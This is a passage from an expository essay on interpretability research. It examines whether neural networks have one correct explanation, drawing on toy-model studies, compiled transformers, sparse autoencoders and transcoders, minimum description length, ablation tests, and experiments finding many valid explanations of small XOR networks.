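They focused on the 100 random directions, which aren't exactly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 3 per cent, so a little of each feature leaks into the other 99 outputs on its way through the fixed matrices. The correct answers don't include this leakage, which means that the neurons have to cancel it as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, training asked the neurons for this:

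ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here M is a *mixing matrix* that lists the corrections needed for the leakage. Nobody had meant to make it part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with different versions of M. When they set M to zero, leaving only the 100 ReLUs, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution that ignores half the functions. Up to a point, the error fell almost in proportion as they made M larger. A random symmetric matrix worked nearly as well as the one in the original network.

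Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the network's advantage came from the mixing matrix M and not from a way of sharing neurons between functions. To check whether the mixing had only helped training find a clever solution that would also work without it, they trained a network with the mixing and then continued its training on the ReLUs alone. The error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above it. The neurons mostly work along the 50 or so directions in which M has positive eigenvalues, which are the directions that M scales without reversing. The researchers admit they still don't fully understand how the trained network works.

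This undermines the designers' account of what the parts do more than their list of parts. The components that APD found still passed most of their ablation tests. But each was supposed to compute one ReLU, and much of what the neurons compute is a correction that involves all the features at once. Such a correction might divide more naturally into 50 directions than into 100 features. Nobody has shown that dividing it by direction would score better by APD's criteria. Inputs with about one feature on at a time tend to favour a division by feature, as they did for the pentagon, so APD's success with 100 components is weak evidence that the network has 100 mechanisms.

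The task doesn't fix how many functions the network learns. When Bhagat and colleagues made each feature active on at least 20 per cent of inputs, the trained network typically used one neuron for each of about half the functions and approximated the rest with a constant. The designers of that network would have been wrong to expect 100 mechanisms. Braun and colleagues' third toy model may have a similar problem to their second, because it spreads the same task over two layers of 25 neurons. However, Bhagat and colleagues studied only the one-layer version.

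Researchers have since repaired the model by removing the residual connection, which eliminated the leakage, and by training on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the functions is no longer a good strategy. In the repaired network, each feature switches on its own group of five to seven neurons, and the groups overlap. Given the groups, weights built from only three numbers produce an error within about 13 per cent of the trained network's. This network does seem to compute more functions than it has neurons. However, the researchers learned how it works by analysing the trained network, so their knowledge rests on the kind of explanation that toy models were supposed to help us judge.

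This episode gives some support to the belief in ground truth. Experiments showed that the designers were mistaken about their own network, which suggests that there was a fact for them to be mistaken about. But their mistake also means that an answer isn't correct just because the designers gave it.

### Writing the weights by hand

Braun and colleagues also wrote a network by hand. Its inputs are a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is 1 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0 otherwise. Each control bit switches on one function, a random mixture of waves, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Each function has its own ten ReLU neurons, spread over two layers, which approximate it with straight segments.

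For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + 10α − 12), where α is its control bit. If α is 1, this is ReLU(x − 2), which is zero until x reaches 2 and then rises in a straight line. If α is 0, it is ReLU(x − 12), which is always zero because x never exceeds 5. The outputs of several neurons that start to rise at different points add up to a line with several bends.

The designers' answer is four components, one for each function. This is about as secure as such an answer can be, because the functions share no neurons and a function contributes nothing when its control bit is off. It also compares well with treating each of the 40 neurons as a component. In each of the two layers, a function reads from two inputs and writes to one output, so the total rank of its matrices is at most 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. A single neuron has a total rank of 2. If three of a function's neurons are on, describing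 them separately takes three components with a total rank of 6, while describing the whole function takes one component with no more rank. Separate neurons need less rank only when one or two of them are on.

APD reproduced this network's outputs almost perfectly, but small changes to the method's settings gave very different components. Braun and colleagues present one result they picked from many runs. Each component in it mostly contains the weights for one function, but some also contain weights that don't exist in the network, and some of the network's output weights seem to be in the wrong components.

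Sharkey told Filan that the problem came from using gradients to estimate how much each component matters. The neuron described above shows how these estimates can be wrong. Suppose the neuron's output weight is 1 and one component contains all the neuron's weights except the bias, which APD doesn't decompose. The last two columns compare APD's importance score with the effect of removing the component.

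| x | Control bit | APD's score | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 12.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 2 |

The score is correctly zero whenever the neuron is off. But between the last two rows, the neuron's real effect grows twentyfold while its score rises by less than a third. This is because most of the score comes from the large weight on the control bit, where a small change would have a big effect. Early in training, when every component contains bits of several functions, errors like this could easily lead APD to adjust the wrong components. Braun and colleagues suspect another cause. APD's measure of simplicity adds up ranks layer by layer, so it may penalise a component too heavily for having a few weights in a layer of their own.

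Both are faults in the method, and the designers' account is no reason to excuse them. Braun and colleagues also suggest that APD may have struggled because they wrote the network by hand instead of training it. That may be true, and a method for trained networks doesn't have to work on every handwritten one. But if researchers can blame a failure on the network being unnatural, they should be equally cautious about successes on such networks.

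### Compiling a program into weights

Writing weights by hand is slow, so *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler to do it. The compiler turns programs in a simple language called RASP into transformers, the kind of network used in language models. One example program reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position.

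The compiler works out which steps of a program depend on which, and what values each step can produce. It turns steps that deal with one position at a time into layers of neurons, which often work as lookup tables, and it turns steps that gather information from several positions into attention heads. It then arranges these pieces in layers and gives each variable its own dimensions. The network that counts x's has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions.

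The designers of a compiled network know where every variable is and can check whether a method finds it there, but they don't necessarily know the one correct way to divide up the weights. Tracr merges consecutive steps that deal with one position at a time, so a program that doubles a number and then adds one should give the same network as a program that does both in a single step. Nobody could tell from the weights which program the designer wrote. A layer that works as a lookup table might also be one component, or one component for each entry in the table.

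Compiled networks also look very different from trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses a network's variables into fewer dimensions. They kept all the other weights fixed and trained the smaller network to match the original's output at every layer and its final answers. The network that counts x's could work with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

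A network that sorts numbers gave a more surprising result. The original network stores each number's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position. The compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations at each layer no longer closely matched the original's. It seemed to store the position as a single number in one dimension. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the labels from the compiler "no longer serve as the exact ground truth". Training had made the designers' account partly wrong, even though they trained only one matrix and trained it to preserve the original computation.

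Researchers have used compiled networks to test automatic methods for finding *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) is about recovering a program from the network it was compiled into.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to combine a known program with realistic weights. They trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, most of them from compiled programs. During training, they repeatedly ran a network on one input while replacing one part's activations with those from another input. If the part corresponded to a step in the program, they made the same swap in the program and trained the network to match the program's output. If it corresponded to nothing in the program, they trained the network so that the swap wouldn't affect its output.

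They needed the second requirement because parts that weren't supposed to matter often mattered a great deal without it. With it, the 16 main networks passed every such test on the validation data. Their weights also looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do.

Even so, when Gupta and colleagues set the activations of a supposedly irrelevant part to zero, the output sometimes changed. Their training ensures only that these parts' contribution doesn't vary from input to input, so they can still contribute a constant that the rest of the network needs, much like the neurons in Yavuz's experiment with capital cities. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. The circuits are also known only at the level of whole attention heads and layers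 of neurons, so they can't be used to decide which of two methods divides a single head correctly.

The benchmark separated two methods that earlier comparisons had found about equally good. ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every test. The small gradients could explain Subnetwork Probing's poor score, which would then partly reflect how they made the networks. Another method, which adds up gradients at several points, did about as well as ACDC, so the problem isn't with gradients in general.

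Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test. They argue that if a method can't find the right circuits in these small networks, it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That is a reasonable presumption, but a method could also fail because the small networks have some peculiarity that ordinary networks don't share, as APD might have on the handwritten network.

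### A chip with a known design

Neuroscientists also lack a known correct explanation of what they study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know how all of its roughly 3,500 transistors are connected and what they are for. Jonas and Kording studied the chip while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its behaviours.

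In one experiment, researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time to see which of three games would still start. Many transistors were needed for all three games and many others for none, but some were needed for only one, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors belonged to general-purpose circuits, like the ones that add numbers, and were not specific to the game. Researchers using this method on a brain might mistakenly conclude that a part needed for only one behavior exists specifically for it.

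Other methods had mixed results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in controlling it. An analysis of the chip's overall activity detected its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but fell far short of describing how the chip processes information. They recommended that scientists test their methods on systems like this one, whose workings are already known.

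The removal experiment gave accurate results about those three games, but they don't show that a transistor needed for only one of the games exists specifically for that game. Filan similarly said that we need to see a car in enough different situations to tell its parts apart. Testing a wider range of programs would probably have shown that the Donkey Kong transistors were useful for many other things. An interpretability researcher who finds a component that matters only for questions about capitals faces the same problem, but has no engineers' drawings to check it against.

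### From toys to real networks

Some researchers call the lack of a known answer the *ground truth problem*. Suppose one method indicates that a network recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, and another indicates that it uses their eyes and tails. Researchers can throw out methods that fail basic checks, but this doesn't help if both pass. Choosing the explanation that looks more sensible would be worse, because the network may not work in a way that looks sensible to us.

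When researchers don't know what a network computes, they usually test explanation methods on toy models, but a test can be even simpler. Some methods score how much each part of an input contributes to the output. To test one, we can replace the network with a program that adds up its inputs. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 2, the output is 10, and the method should give scores of 3, 5 and 2. If it doesn't, we can see exactly which scores are wrong.

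But a method that passes this test might still be useless for a language model. Each InterpBench network performs one task, whereas a language model performs a vast number of them with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because these networks have too few features for the results to mean much. Lindner and colleagues advise researchers to treat a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

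Large networks may also contain kinds of structure that nobody thought to put in a toy model, and scaling up the toy model only adds more features and functions of the same kind. Researchers can write down the right answer for a network that sorts numbers because they already understand sorting. If a language model does something that nobody has a concept for, they can't build a toy model of it to test whether their methods would detect it.

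## Whether the shortest description is the true one

Researchers can measure the length of a network's description even when nobody knows what the network is doing. Under the minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reviews, the shortest description is the best explanation. This suits constructivists, because they can count bits without first deciding whether a correct explanation exists.

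Jorma Rissanen, who did most to develop the principle, didn't think it had to identify a true model. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Rissanen regarded statistical models as languages for describing regularities in data, with no "true state of nature" behind them. Grünwald also rejects the complaint that the principle assumes simple theories are more likely to be true. He calls it a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. But he still uses truth as a sanity check. If one of the candidate models did generate the data, a good method should find it given enough data, because a method that fails in this case can't be trusted in harder ones.

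Researchers have run similar checks on transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both methods look for short descriptions, meaning ones in which few units are active on each input. In the two tests below, the researchers knew the right description, and training moved away from it because a wrong one was shorter. A constructivist must then either maintain that the shorter description is better or add a requirement that closely resembles truth.

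### A transcoder that memorises

Olah began with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so the layer outputs 0.4. The layer handles each input separately. Olah trained transcoders to imitate it on data in which each input was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, with a penalty for using many units at once. The transcoders easily learned the layer's own solution, with one unit for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side.

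He then added a repeated data point, p, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up just 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a unit that responded specifically to p and output p, and the units for the first three inputs stopped responding to p. The layer doesn't treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

The transcoder memorised p because training penalised active units. A faithful transcoder needs three active units to handle p, but a transcoder that has memorised p needs only one. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often p recurred multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

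We made up some simple weights to illustrate the drawback of memorising. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. The unit for the positive side of x₁ computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the units for x₂ and x₃ do the same with the inputs swapped. The table shows the first three inputs and outputs.

| Input | Correct output | Output of the memorising version | Active units, faithful version | Active units, memorising version |
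|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The memorising version does well if the data consist mostly of p and inputs with one feature on, but it fails when two of the three features occur together.

The memorising version may still be shorter under a stricter count of bits, even though it needs an extra unit. Suppose the layer has 100 inputs, so that the faithful transcoder has 200 units and it takes about 8 bits to say which one is active. Memorising p saves about 16 bits each time p occurs. The extra unit has 200 weights, which take 6,400 bits at 32 bits each, so the savings offset them after p has occurred 400 times.

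The short description captures a real feature of the data. The point p keeps recurring, so an efficient record of the data would give it its own code. But the transcoder was supposed to describe the layer. A unit like this would be correct for a layer that had memorised p, and Olah thinks that real models very likely memorise some data points.

Olah proposed adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's *Jacobian* and the layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on the corresponding input, whereas in the memorising version each depends on all three inputs. This is why lowering the first input to 0.9 lowered all three outputs in the table above. Comparing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah compared their effects on random directions. With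 the penalty, the memorising unit disappeared, although the units for the three features were still slightly wrong.

Olah doesn't present this as a complete solution. A transcoder might artificially improve its match by adding barely active units with large weights, which would change its Jacobian with little penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those things, and a good explanation should probably leave them out. He asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

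A constructivist could say that the remedy only widens what we want a short description of, from the layer's outputs alone to the outputs and how they respond to small changes. The memorising unit describes those responses badly. This is a reasonable answer, but the constructivist needs a reason to care about the responses on data where the outputs already match, and the obvious reason is that they show how the layer works.

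Olah notes that a transcoder for a single layer can't stray too far from the network's mechanism, because it has to match the real result after every step. A cross-layer transcoder may stray further, since each of its units can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model that performs true-or-false logic and whose mechanism is known. The transcoder could replace a deep circuit, which takes several steps in sequence, with a sum of shallow circuits that take one step each. This still matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

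### The wrong number of active units

Anyone who trains an SAE has to decide how many of its units should be active on a typical input. Researchers usually treat this as a free choice. They plot the SAE's error against the number of active units, and if two SAEs use the same number, they prefer the one with the smaller error.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this practice on artificial activations. They gave each feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and made each activation by adding up the directions of the features that were on. A correct SAE should therefore have one unit for each direction.

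Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a small test with five features, of which an average of two were on at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active units learned the five directions perfectly. They then lowered the average to 1.8 active units and started the SAE at the correct answer, but training moved it away. The units for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended *not* to occur with the others, the units absorbed a negative amount of its direction instead. When the features were independent, no mixing occurred.

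The negative case could be a problem in language models because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry that includes a negative component for Harry Potter.

They use an example with two features to prove why mixing features can reduce an SAE's error. Suppose feature 1 is on by itself 40 per cent of the time, both features are on 40 per cent of the time, and neither is on otherwise. Each feature has strength 1, and the SAE may use only one unit per input. With the correct directions, the SAE has to leave out one feature whenever both are on, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs and an average error of 0.4. If we instead point the first unit halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the input perfectly when both are on and has a squared error of 0.5 when only feature 1 is on. The average error falls to 0.2,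 but the unit no longer represents either feature.

A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 on at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 5, 11 and 18 active units. The SAE with 11 learned the true features. The one with 18 learned many of them but mixed others together, and the one with 5 mixed features in every unit. The researchers then limited the correct dictionary to 5 active units and compared its error with that of the SAE trained with 5.

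| Dictionary, with 5 active units | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Learned in training, with mixed features | 2.73 |
| Correct features | 4.88 |

Someone who judged the two dictionaries by their reconstructions would discard the correct one. Raising the number of active units later didn't fully correct the features. An SAE that went gradually from 2 active units to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, whereas one that went from 20 down to 11 learned the correct ones.

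This test is weaker evidence against the minimum description length principle than it seems, because it mistakenly fixed the length first and then compared only the error. With only 5 active units, the correct dictionary can't describe an input that contains 11 features, but with 11 it can describe the data almost perfectly. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that the principle adds the length of a theory to the length of the data when described with its help, which automatically trades off simplicity against fit. If we counted the length needed to describe the errors as well as the active units, the correct dictionary might well give the shortest total description.

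Researchers have found this hard to apply to real SAEs. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an earlier method based on description length could only compare SAEs with nearly the same error, so they couldn't use it to determine how many units should be active. They propose measuring how much the directions in a dictionary overlap on average instead. The directions overlap more when many units have absorbed some of the same features. In the large test, the overlap was smallest at 11 active units.

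In SAEs trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active units. The SAEs also detected concepts best at around 200, across more than 100 tests. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active units. But the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range in one of the models, so it is more useful for ruling out bad settings than for finding an exact number. A whole SAE may not even have one right number. In one layer of Gemma, 750 active units seemed to be too many for some units and too few for others.

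The correct features in the artificial test are the ones Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to generate the data. No network used them to compute anything. A constructivist can therefore agree that an SAE failed to recover those features and still doubt that a language model has one correct list of features.

### Short in which language?

Description length depends on the language of the description, and a theorem limits how much. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data D in a programming language A is the length of the shortest program in A that prints D and then stops. We can write it as K<sub>A</sub>(D). The *invariance theorem* holds that for any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for all data D,

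|K<sub>A</sub>(D) − K<sub>B</sub>(D)| ≤ c

The reason is that we can write a translator from one language to the other. If we have a short program in B, we can put a translator in front of it and get a program in A that does the same thing. The translator has a fixed length, however long the data are.

A fixed difference in length hardly matters when we describe a huge amount of data. But Grünwald warns that the theorem is little help with small amounts of data, for which the shortest description may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases, which take 480 bits at 32 bits each. A translator just 100 characters long takes 800 bits. The fixed difference can therefore be larger than a complete list of the network's parameters, let alone the difference in length between describing its matrix as five columns and describing it as two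 rows. Someone could make either description shorter by choosing a language with a brief command for it.

Larger networks only partly avoid the problem. At 32 bits each, 67 million parameters take more than 2 billion bits, so the translator adds almost nothing to the total. But when we compare two decompositions of the same network, the difference in their lengths may still be small compared with the translator. The theorem also covers only length, so two languages could give descriptions of almost the same length that divide the network in completely different ways.

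No program can find the shortest description of every set of data. For practical methods, researchers therefore have to choose more limited languages in which a program can calculate the shortest description.

Grünwald argues that the choice need not be arbitrary. In the modern version of the principle, a model's complexity depends on how many distinguishably different patterns it can fit, regardless of how it is written down. His example compares Stevens' and Fechner's formulas for how bright a light seems, each of which has two adjustable numbers. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula, Stevens' formula fitted 67 per cent of them better. Stevens' formula is more flexible and therefore more complex by this measure, so the modern version selects Fechner's when both fit equally well.

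This is a good answer for statisticians comparing families of formulas, provided the families meet certain conditions. It doesn't immediately help someone who wants to divide up a single network whose parameters are already fixed. That would require a general measure of a component's simplicity, which Bushnaq and colleagues admit they lack. They want a short description of the computation that turns inputs into outputs, but their method minimises the length of a description of the parameters used on each input, which they call "merely a proxy measure".

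One of their stand-ins for simplicity is rank, but a component of rank 1 can still contain several mechanisms. Suppose eight circuits each have rank 1, all write to the same neurons in the same proportions, and are never in use together. Their sum also has rank 1. If we merge them, one component is still in use whenever any of the eight is needed, so separating them would lower neither the rank nor the number of components in use. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in their language model, where some components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

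Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on how often each component is needed, roughly the number of uses multiplied by its logarithm. A component used 500 times incurs a penalty of about 4,480, while two components each used 250 times incur about 3,990 in total, so splitting the component lowers the penalty. They partly justify the formula by arguing that an error in a frequently used component affects more outputs, so recording that component precisely enough takes more bits. But they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best stand-ins for description length. If two decompositions are close in length, a different stand-in could easily reverse which one counts as shorter.

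### How much error to accept

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure length, they would still have to decide how much error a shorter description may have. Suppose there are three decompositions of the same network:

| Decomposition | Length | Error | Best if one unit of error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 8 | less than 2 units of length |
| Medium | 20 | 3 | between 2 and 10 |
| Long | 40 | 1 | more than 10 |

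None of these descriptions is both shorter and more accurate than another. They lie on a tradeoff curve, often called a *Pareto frontier*, and we can't pick the best one until we know how much accuracy matters relative to length.

In statistics, the data can determine how to balance simplicity against fit. Grünwald uses the example of fitting a curve to scattered points. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, but it takes many bits to describe. A smooth curve takes fewer bits but leaves errors, which take more bits to correct. Both lengths are measured in bits, so we can add them and choose the curve with the smallest total.

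Filan suggested doing the same for networks, since we can interpret a squared error as a probability and convert it into bits. But Sharkey's doubts about a single best tradeoff seem justified, because the conversion requires a noise level, which sets how large an error has to be to count as surprising. Someone who measures falling objects can estimate the noise in the measurements, but a network has essentially no noise, because it gives the same output every time it processes the same input. If we pick a noise level for a network, we are deciding how accurate we want the description to be.

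If we require a description to reproduce the network's outputs exactly, which description is shortest depends on how many inputs we include. A simplified description gets longer with every new input because its errors need correcting, while a complete list of the parameters never needs correcting. Grünwald notes that the minimum description length principle may select more and more complex models as the data grow, and we can feed a network as many inputs as we like. With enough inputs, the complete list of parameters could become the shortest exact description, even though it explains almost nothing.

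A good trade-off between size and performance doesn't show that a description is faithful either. Some researchers explain a network by pruning away everything that a task doesn't seem to need and studying what remains. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that similar methods can produce good performance on vision tasks even from a network with random weights. Pruning may therefore have created the small circuit that remains. The essay warns against aiming only for smaller circuits with better performance.

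Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the whole curve. Their current method treats most components as either important or unimportant for an input, although components affect the output to different degrees. A future method could rank them, so that a reader could start with a rough account of the few that matter most and add others until the account became exact. This would fit the real-patterns view well, because both accounts would describe something in the network. It would also suit someone who believes in ground truth, provided that the detailed account only added to the rough one and never divided the network differently.

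### How much faithfulness to demand

Researchers can rule out descriptions that are short but wrong, such as the lookup table, by requiring a decomposition to survive ablation. But they then have to decide how hard to search for an ablation it doesn't survive.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model with an automatic search. The search can remove all or part of any supposedly unimportant component, and at each step it adjusts how much of each to remove to make the model's predictions worse. They then measured the *divergence* between the resulting predictions and the original ones, which is zero if the two are identical.

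| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to each of its 50,277 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) would score at most about 10.8 on this measure as usually defined. After 320 steps, removing components that the decomposition counts as unimportant had made the model far worse than random guessing. After 20 steps, its text still made some sense.

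However, a long enough search may find a failure in even a sensible decomposition, because unused circuits always interfere a little with the active ones. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a network that has more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of those circuits on each input.

Suppose there are 10,000 unused circuits, and each adds either 0.001 or −0.001 to the output at random. The positive and negative amounts mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.1, which is small if the active circuits produce an output of 1. Removing all the unused circuits makes little difference, and so does removing a random half of them. But a search that can remove any of the unused circuits will remove the roughly 5,000 with negative contributions and keep the rest. The interference then adds up to about 5, five times the output of the active circuits.

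A completely strict test would therefore count thousands of these circuits as important on that input, and on every other input too. We would lose the short account in which the network uses only a few circuits at a time. But the 5,000 removals do so much damage only because they match the interference on one input. On another input, the signs would differ, so the same removals would do much less harm.

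Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference in their test by requiring the search to apply the same removals to a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit accidental interference on any one text. The score of 40.2 is harder to attribute to such interference because the same removals produced it across 128 passages of 512 tokens each. Some of the damage may still come from interference, since the search can tailor thousands of removals to that batch. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

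Their example of editing a model shows why they would judge robustness by the ablations researchers might realistically perform. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes some components that matter only in texts about biology. The model should behave as before on other texts. These removals are very unlikely to match the interference on a text about tax law, and if they did, the model would go wrong on that text and few others. But if the decomposition were systematically wrong, so that the "biology" components also mattered in many other contexts, the edit could damage the model in all of them. A robustness test should be able to detect this second kind of failure, but it doesn't need to rule out the first.

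On this approach, how strict the test should be depends on which changes people plan to make and which texts they care about, much as a constructivist would expect. But once researchers have settled on the removals and the texts, they can't choose the result. They have to run the model to find out whether its output changes.

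## Whether strict standards leave only one explanation

A strict test can show that an explanation is wrong. Finding out whether only one explanation passes requires listing every candidate, which is practical only for very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks of about a dozen neurons at most, trained on simple logical tasks. Nearly every network had many explanations that met the standards interpretability researchers already use.

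### Every explanation of XOR

Their main example is XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (NAND). Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. A full explanation of a network that computes XOR has to specify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

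Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs after they delete everything else, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as valid if it made no mistakes, and an interpretation of it as valid if they could read every neuron's activations as 0s and 1s that matched a logic gate.

Other researchers choose an algorithm first, then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They check the match by swapping values between inputs, much as Gupta and colleagues did when they trained networks to follow known programs. Suppose we think a certain neuron holds the answer to "are both inputs 1?" We run the network on (1, 1), record the neuron's activation and paste it into a run on (0, 1). The same swap changes the algorithm's output from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change the same way.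 An explanation passes if the network and the algorithm agree on every such swap.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Pluralists needed incompatible explanations at a single level of description to support their view, and Méloux and colleagues designed their experiment to find them.

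In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network in the algorithm-first search. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Some of this variety comes from how the search interprets a neuron. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one small circuit in another network of the same size. The dividing lines they give for the circuit's first neuron imply this pattern.

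| Inputs | Activation | Reading if the line is at 0.321 | Reading if the line is at −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above both lines | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between the lines | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Below both lines | 0 | 0 |

With the higher line, the neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. With the lower line, it computes NAND. The second neuron follows the same pattern. In 12 of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR. In the other 12, the first computes NOR and the second computes NAND.

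Someone who believes in ground truth could object that neither neuron computes either gate. Each neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, so it roughly tracks that number, and the two readings would not appear if the search allowed more than gates. The problem would then be misspecification at least as much as non-identifiability, in the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

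The swapping test also seems to settle which neuron computes AND or NAND, but not which computes OR. When Méloux and colleagues ran the algorithm-first search on this network, every surviving explanation gave AND or NAND to the second neuron and never to the first. The comparison between the two searches is rough, because one runs the circuit by itself and the other runs the whole network. Of the 56 formulas they tried, four survived, in 12 arrangements. A few of these are effectively duplicates. The second formula, for example, uses the same neurons as the first and only exchanges their 0s and 1s. Others differ in substance, because the first and third neurons each pass the test as the one that computes OR.

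### More neurons, more explanations

The number of explanations grew when Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one arrangement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. The true numbers of explanations are higher, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits.

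Training networks longer, to a very low error, slightly reduced the number of valid algorithms but still left more than one. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Giving the network more tasks had a larger effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Beyond four, the change was not statistically significant. A network with more tasks presumably has fewer spare neurons that could serve the same function. This gives people who believe a network has one correct explanation some hope for language models, which perform a vast number of tasks, but language models also have vastly more neurons.

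The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Dropping uniqueness or demanding more

One of two responses that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that explanations let us predict and control the network. They point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. This comparison supports constructivism less than it may seem to, because physicists know how to translate between the two formulations. The formulations are more like Fahrenheit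 and Celsius than like two rival algorithms in different neurons.

The other response is to tighten the standards. Méloux and colleagues doubt that ties should be broken by choosing the smallest circuit, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They are more hopeful about a fuller version of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

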